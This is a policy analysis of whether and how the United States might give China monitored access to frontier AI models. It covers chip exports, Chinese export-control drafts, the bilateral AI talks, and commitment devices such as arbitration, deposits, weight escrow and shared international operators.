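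In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By then Beijing was preparing to let companies buy a limited number. Analysts told Feng (2026, *Game-changer?*) that Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" and was still aiming for self-sufficiency. ByteDance and Tencent got the first deliveries in August. The United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

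Sales then rose sharply for one quarter. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the three months to 25 October. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, that would be 96,000 chips, which is consistent with a Reuters report that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s. But Reuters also reported that around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. Even if all ten approved buyers had received 10,000, Beijing would have let in only one chip for every six still in Hong Kong.

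In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China but did not explain why. It was under political pressure at home over its Chinese business, so Beijing may not have been the only cause. Reuters reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a "paucity of orders" as China tried to build its own chips. The stock of chips in Hong Kong suggests that companies ordered little because their government would not let the chips in.

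### What companies want and what the state permits

A Chinese laboratory has to compete this year, so it will take the best chips and models it can get. Its government also has to consider what happens if Washington cuts off supplies later, and whether Chinese suppliers can survive American competition. A survey of Chinese programmers would therefore be a poor guide to whether Beijing would accept an access arrangement.

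The H200 episode suggests that Beijing might permit a frontier American model for finding flaws in important software, where Chinese models are clearly behind. Beijing let in a limited number of American chips for a task that Chinese chips did badly, and meant this to be temporary. Zhou Hongyi, who founded the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, has said that China needs to develop its own Mythos. Even if Beijing agrees, it might use the American model until China has its own, and the Chinese think tank's request for Mythos also suggests this. Beijing would have less reason to permit an American model for office work, because Chinese models already do that well enough and a foreign service would take customers from their developers.

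Beijing is likely to be more cautious about American models than about American chips, because a company that owns an H200 can keep running Chinese models on it after a dispute with Washington but would lose access to Claude. On the other hand, a model served from abroad would leave China's own chips free for other work and take no sales from its chipmakers.

Beijing protests when Washington restricts technology that Beijing discourages Chinese companies from using. On 16 November the US Commerce Department required licences for shipping advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to prevent Chinese firms from using the chips there. American companies were exempt. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and warned of countermeasures. Beijing's protests are consistent with its own discouragement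 if it wants to decide for itself when Chinese companies use American technology. Monitored access would leave much of that decision with Washington.

CNAS quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, as saying that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts", apparently meaning copying American models. Global Times reported in *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, thinks Washington wants the two countries to manage AI's risks together while the United States keeps its technological advantage. An offer of monitored access without the weights would closely fit that description. Because Global Times is a state newspaper, Cui's comment probably shows how Beijing would describe such an offer in public, but it is weaker evidence of what officials would accept in private.

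### China's own models, and possible limits on them

China also supplies AI models. Its companies have released the weights of most of their leading models. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), this has won them trust and users around the world but cost them revenue. A foreign government that downloads one of these models can use it privately and keep it permanently, which makes monitored access to American models look less generous.

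In the early summer of 2026 China's commerce ministry held meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to their best models, including unreleased ones, according to three people familiar with the talks who spoke to Reuters (The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, 2026). Officials also discussed treating the theft or leak of AI technology as a national security offence. In May a group of Chinese legal experts had proposed sorting open models into tiers. Developers would only have to register basic models, more advanced ones would need a security review, and the most sensitive would stay in China or never be released to the public.

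On 16 October, China's government published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to its export-control list. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the new controls would not cover access through APIs, so the draft distinguishes using a model from possessing its weights, as an offer of monitored access would.

| What a Chinese company might offer abroad | Treatment in the October draft |
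|---|---|
| Use through an API, website or app | No control |
| Weights and research already in public | No control |
| A covered model on the company's own servers abroad | Counts as an export, but could get an automatic licence |
| New open weights above the thresholds | Needs a licence, which could be automatic for open-source work |
| Models trained on the most sensitive state data, and agents for defence or core government work | Ban on exporting the core technology |

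The last row comes from Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), and the commerce ministry's promise of automatic licences comes from Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*.

According to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026), a model would meet the thresholds in China's proposed export controls if it had at least two trillion weights, took 10^26 calculations to train, or ranked in the world's top ten on certain leaderboards. Reports differ on whether it must also have been trained on "important data". Moonshot's Kimi K3 is above the size threshold, but anyone can already download it, so the controls would first affect its successors. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion weights.

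The draft could be mild if officials grant automatic licences freely, since companies would then mostly have to fill in a form. However, ChinaTalk notes that exporters had to start registering at once, before the rules were final, which no earlier revision of the list had required. Beijing would at least learn who was exporting what. Public consultation closed on 15 November.

The Chinese draft is more permissive about access than the American order of June, which stopped foreigners from using two Anthropic models remotely. But strict licensing would make Chinese open weights a less reliable fallback for any government that depended on them. A government could keep the version it had downloaded but might never get the next one.

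Strict licensing could also complicate an American offer. China's best models are now mostly public, so anyone can test roughly how far China lags. If the most capable ones stayed inside the country, as the legal experts suggested for the most sensitive tier, Washington would have to guess the gap and might offer Beijing something that Chinese companies already had.

### Whether access belongs in the talks

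In May 2026 the two governments agreed to hold official talks on AI. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that these talks should leave out American models, chip exports and limits on open-weight models. They want technical experts from both countries to compare how they test models and reduce risks. Each side would then act for its own reasons, without asking for anything in return. As a precedent, they cite the 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi both said that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, without either making his country's restraint depend on the other's.

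MacCarthy and Schonander also point to an AI meeting in Geneva in 2024. The Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Talks about a request for Mythos could easily drift the same way. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that Chinese institutions might find American models useful for cyber defence, but they quote the consultant Paul Triolo, who calls such access "politically radioactive" in the United States.

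This is a good reason to leave access out of the technical experts' talks. It is a weaker reason not to discuss access at all, because Triolo's phrase describes American politics in July and is little evidence of whether a deal would make either country safer. MacCarthy and Schonander themselves would allow separate talks on export controls.

Other analysts want the dialogue to produce commitments. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, has called for agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, to a lesser extent, America's. Triolo thinks the two governments could define red lines on matters including model theft. Neither proposes offering China access in exchange, and McGuire wants the United States to keep the largest lead it can. But China is unlikely to accept limits on its own development without getting something in return. *Before parity* suggested using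 access to Mythos as the incentive, a role that an exchange of testing methods could not fill.

So far the talks have stayed close to the modest version. In September the governments agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Triolo said that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely reason to use it. Both governments would first have to require their own companies to report such incidents, and then agree on which were serious enough to pass on. By 17 November they had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

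The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The summit produced the agreement on human involvement in military decisions. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety. Trump said afterwards that the two countries could work on safeguards together, but also that "whoever wins SI wins". SI, short for super intelligence, is his administration's term for AI. McGuire thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

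If Washington offered access, the offer might well come from the two presidents instead of the AI dialogue. Trump announced the H200 sales after meeting Xi, and the Commerce Department had to work out the conditions afterwards. A president can act faster than a panel of experts, but Beijing would have reason to fear that the next trade dispute would end the service. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and their current trade truce lasts only until 10 January.

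## Ways to make access harder to withdraw

If the trade truce between China and the United States ended in January, a Chinese ministry that had started using an American model in December could lose access within weeks. The provider's power to withdraw access makes the offer safer for the provider but less valuable to the recipient. A good commitment would make withdrawal hard during an unrelated dispute, such as one over tariffs, but keep it easy after theft, copying or an attack.

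### Listed grounds, notice and arbitration

An agreement can list the only grounds on which the provider may end the service. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working note from the research organisation Forethought, includes such a list in its draft treaty for an international project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence). It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Countries outside the project could buy restricted API access while they remained "in good standing". They would lose that standing if they trained a model with more than 10^27 calculations without permission or attacked a member, including by hacking.

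Deciding that a country had lost its standing would take two-thirds of the votes. The United States would have 52% and the eight other founders would share 15%, so Washington could not cut off a country alone. With all eight founders on its side, it would have 67%, just enough. This would protect a country such as Brazil fairly well, but it would protect China less because all eight are close American partners. To qualify, China would also have to stop training frontier models, a much bigger commitment than promising not to steal.

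A notice period would give the recipient time to switch to a fallback before the service stopped. In the earlier example of a one-year cut-off, two months' notice would reduce an unprepared government's loss from 40 to 24. But a recipient could also use the time to copy the model. In two months, the 10,000 officials in the earlier example would receive nearly as many tokens of answers as DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. The provider would therefore want an exception allowing it to suspend the service at once if it suspected copying or theft, but it could misuse that exception in other disputes. To limit this, the agreement could make emergency suspensions expire after, say, 14 days unless an outside panel confirmed them.

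Arbitrators from third countries could decide whether the provider had a valid reason to withdraw access. In a case about copying, the evidence would be the provider's logs and perhaps intelligence reports, which the provider would not want to show the recipient. The arbitrators would have to either ignore that evidence or rely on claims the recipient couldn't answer. A ruling might also take a year, and the recipient could never recover the use it lost in the meantime. It would probably get money instead, as Iran did from Eurodif. Continuing the service under a low usage cap until the ruling would limit the harm to both sides.

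None of these terms would help much if only the company had agreed to them, because an export order would override its contract. The US government would have to commit to them too, and a later president could abandon that commitment. A treaty would be harder to abandon, but two-thirds of the Senate would first have to vote to give China access to frontier AI.

### Deposits and reserved chips

The provider's government could back its promise with a deposit. Suppose Washington placed $2 billion with a bank in a third country, and the bank had to pay it to China if arbitrators found that the United States had ended the service without valid grounds. At the prices used earlier, serving 10,000 officials would cost about $4.1 million a year, so the deposit would equal nearly 500 years of fees. It would more than compensate the officials, but Washington might still give up the money to win a large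 concession in a trade dispute.

Both governments would have to trust the bank to pay. Because Swift suspended Iranian banks in 2018, China might doubt that a European bank would pay it against Washington's wishes.

The recipient could also make a deposit, which it would lose if arbitrators found that it had stolen the weights. This could deter theft even if the recipient had a good fallback for the service. If the provider received the forfeited deposit, it would gain from a false accusation, so the agreement could send the money to an international charity instead. Paying the recipient's fees in advance would make access easier to withdraw, because the provider would already have the money. A third party could hold the fees and release them each month.

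A provider short of computing power might also slow a rival's service. Reserving chips for the recipient would address this risk, and the provider couldn't then plausibly blame a slowdown on a shortage. The recipient could check the speed by sending test requests at random times. Even with reserved chips, though, the provider could still close the recipient's accounts.

A stronger version would put the reserved chips in a third country and let the recipient run an open-weight model on them if the service ended. That would suit an ally with few chips of its own. If the recipient were China, the arrangement would supply the computing power that American export controls are meant to deny it.

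### A supplier outside both countries

A recipient worried that one government might withdraw access would be safer with a second supplier under another government. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a memo hosted by Oxford University's AI governance initiative, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose that "bridge powers" build frontier models together. These are countries with substantial AI talent and computing power, but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. The memo argues that members would have guaranteed access to the partnership's models, unlike customers of American or Chinese companies.

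The partnership would pool computing power, researchers and data. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The European Union plans five large computing sites, each with at least 100,000 AI chips, by 2027. But staying at the frontier is quickly becoming more expensive. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. They warn that these projections are unreliable.

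The founders would decide whether to license the models to members, run them centrally or publish them. Abecassis and colleagues argue that withholding the technology from everyone else would be harder for members with different interests, who would have to agree to it, than for a single state.

The blueprint offers guaranteed access only to members, so China could at most be a customer. The partnership would need American-designed chips, so Washington could still threaten to withhold the next generation unless the partnership stopped serving China. A second supplier would therefore be fully independent only if it also had its own source of chips.

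### Leaving the weights with a third party

In a weight escrow, a third party would hold a copy of the model and release it under agreed conditions. Forethought's 2026 note suggests a similar arrangement. If technically feasible, the weights would be encrypted and each of the nine founders given part of them, so that at least six would have to agree to decrypt them.

One way to share control is to split the decryption key among several holders. The key can be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, with each holder given a different point on the line. Any two holders can then find the key, because two points determine a line, but one holder alone learns nothing, because any number of lines pass through a single point. A more complex curve can raise the number of holders required to six.

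Forethought wants to stop any one founder, particularly the United States, from taking the model for itself. Splitting the key can't do this alone, because the machines that answer requests need the decrypted weights. Forethought also proposes putting half of the project's computing power outside the United States and giving the leaders of all nine founders access to kill switches in the data centres. If any leader could stop the machines alone, and each had a 1% chance per year of doing so wrongly, the project would have about a 9% chance per year of a wrongful shutdown.

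An access arrangement would use escrow for a different purpose, to keep the recipient supplied if the provider broke its promise. Suppose each side chose three keyholders and together they chose three neutral ones. If releasing the weights required six keyholders to agree, the recipient's three would need all three neutral ones, whereas if it required five, they would need only two. Requiring five would better protect the recipient if the provider pressured one neutral government, but it would also make it easier for the recipient to get the weights by bribery.

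The recipient would also need to know that the escrowed file was the model it had been using. It could ask the keyholders to compare the file's fingerprint with the one the provider's servers report through remote attestation. The escrow would need a new deposit with every model update, unlike the IAEA's fuel bank.

The provider would mainly object that nobody could undo a mistaken release. It would therefore probably deposit only an older model, which might be little better than what the recipient could download. A safer design would release the weights to an operator in a third country, and that operator would continue the service without giving the recipient a copy. The operator would need suitable chips, a secure building and a government willing to defy the provider's government.

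### Two leaders serving each other

If each country gave the other access, either could retaliate against a cut-off without waiting for a bank or an arbitrator. This works best when both services are equally valuable. If access to American models were worth 40 to China and access to Chinese models were worth 5 to the United States, the United States would lose much less than China if both services ended.

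Chinese models are currently behind American ones, and Americans can download most of the best Chinese models. If China caught up, its threat to retaliate by withdrawing access would be stronger, but each country would also have less need for the other's models. Mutual access would be most stable if each led in a different field, for example one in cyber defence and the other in industrial robotics. Each would then rely on models it couldn't easily replace, but would also be sending its requests to a rival's servers.

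### An operator owned by many states

An international organisation could run the service so that no single government could end it. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, call one version a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would buy access to models or pay for their development, then distribute access among its members. The idea draws on Gavi, which finances vaccines for poorer countries, and on the nuclear fuel bank.

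The Collaborative would aim to serve countries that companies neglect, for example by adapting models to their languages and training people to use them. More speculatively, it could offer membership to states that accepted rules such as limits on military AI. Ho and colleagues suggest that a neutral coalition with powerful AI might make it less dangerous for a state to fall behind in a race. But they doubt that it could share models powerful enough to have this effect without also spreading dangerous capabilities.

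If the Collaborative only resold access to American models, an order from Washington could cut off all its members at once, as the June order cut off people who used Anthropic's models through cloud companies. To prevent this, it would need its own weights and chips outside the United States.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes an American-led partnership that could give members access to its models through a central API, or send the weights to licensed organisations in each country, which would serve local users under monitoring. The paper compares this to an enrichment plant that sends fuel to power stations. The United States would make the final decisions, and its allies would have a mainly consultative role. They could protect themselves by leaving and taking their resources with them. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, whose machines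 are essential for making advanced chips.

Intelsat, a consortium that built a worldwide communications satellite system, is an example of shared ownership. The United States founded it in 1964 with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Members invested money and received satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to technical information. The consortium launched its first satellite in 1965 and had worldwide coverage by 1969.

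Votes depended on how much each member was expected to use the system. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%, so nothing could pass without it. But for 14 kinds of important decision, it also needed the support of members with another 12.5%. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it permanently.

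These terms were temporary; the founders had agreed to negotiate permanent ones later. In 1973, new agreements capped the American share of votes at 40%. The United States had promised a renegotiation that it expected to reduce its control, and it kept that promise. This is encouraging evidence for shared ownership, but everyone had expected the American technical lead to shrink. Forethought points out that a country expecting its AI lead to grow might be less willing to make such a deal.

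Intelsat's founders also did not have to share control with their main rival. The United States kept the negotiations out of the United Nations partly because it feared the Soviet Union would delay them. The Soviet Union launched a competing system, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it remained small. The AI proposals are similarly cautious about rivals.

| Proposal | Intended members | Position of a rival |
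|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Collaborative | A broad coalition, including countries that companies neglect | Could join by accepting the rules, but the Collaborative might exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes |
| American-led partnership | The United States, its allies and their companies | Outside, with possible inspections |
| Bridge-power partnership | Mid-sized economies | Outside; the partnership aims to reduce dependence on both the United States and China |
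| Forethought's AGI project | Nine founders, then others that invest | China could join as an ordinary member, but not as a founder |

In Forethought's project, new members could buy up to 23% of the shares. Even if China bought all of them, it would be about ten percentage points short of the third of the votes needed to block a major decision. If the founders gave China a veto, it could prevent an unfair cut-off, but it could also block its own suspension after a theft. The other members could exclude an accused state from the vote on its own case, but then the United States and its partners would again decide whether China kept its access.

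An ally that left the American-led partnership might take chipmaking equipment or money with it, while a rival member might take knowledge of how the models worked and where the weights were stored. An operator that included both the United States and China would therefore have to keep both governments' staff away from the weights. It would also have to give each government enough votes to prevent abuse, but not enough to block its own punishment.

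### When a promise costs nothing to break

Supporters of benefit-sharing warn that very advanced AI might give the leading state new weapons, enormous wealth or even protection from nuclear attack. With such a decisive advantage, that state could break any promise without consequences. A rival that foresaw this might refuse a deal today that would otherwise benefit both sides. Supporters do not claim to solve this problem.

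Suppose, again with invented numbers, that access is worth 10 a year to a rival and that it must give up something worth 30 to get it. Each year the provider has a 25% chance of gaining a decisive advantage, and it would end access at the end of the year in which it gained one. Access would then last four years on average and be worth 40, so the rival would gain from the deal. If the chance were 50% a year, access would last two years on average and be worth only 20, so the rival should refuse. This calculation leaves out the rival's greater fear, which is what the provider might do to it after gaining the advantage.

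Most of these remedies fail once the leading state has a decisive advantage. It could ignore arbitrators, forfeit its deposit and leave the international organisation. The recipient could then rely only on what it already had, such as its own laboratories, chips and copies of weights. Kill switches might help if other states recognised the danger and used them before the advantage became decisive. Forethought's report on Intelsat leaves open whether any technical mechanism could enforce commitments against such a state.

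Nobody knows whether an AI lead could become that large. The United States leads Chinese models by about half a year, which has not given it nearly that large an advantage. Forethought's 2026 note considers a scenario in which AI begins to speed up its own development and algorithms become 100,000 times more efficient within a year. At that pace, a country with a half-year lead would have algorithms about 300 times more efficient than its rival's.

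As a partial answer, supporters suggest that the two sides exchange small steps that each can reverse. In a larger deal, China might pause some frontier development without dismantling its laboratories, so that it could restart if the United States broke its word. An access deal could start with scanning the code of a few hospitals, then add office use in some ministries, and later offer newer models. If the parties divided an exchange worth 100 into ten equal steps, a side that went first would risk about 10 at a time instead of all 100.

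However, some steps are less reversible than they look. Suppose a laboratory that is six months behind pauses for a year and then needs another six months to rehire staff and restart its work. If the leader keeps advancing, the laboratory will be two years behind when it resumes. Neither side can take back answers or requests that the other has stored. Early steps should therefore involve little sensitive information and leave the recipient's laboratories running.

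This step-by-step approach suits a promise not to steal better than a promise to stop developing AI, because a state that resumes spying won't have fallen behind in its own research. Even then, small steps only limit how much the rival has given up by the time the provider gains a decisive advantage. The rival would also need inspections or some other way to notice, before the next step is due, that the provider is pulling ahead.
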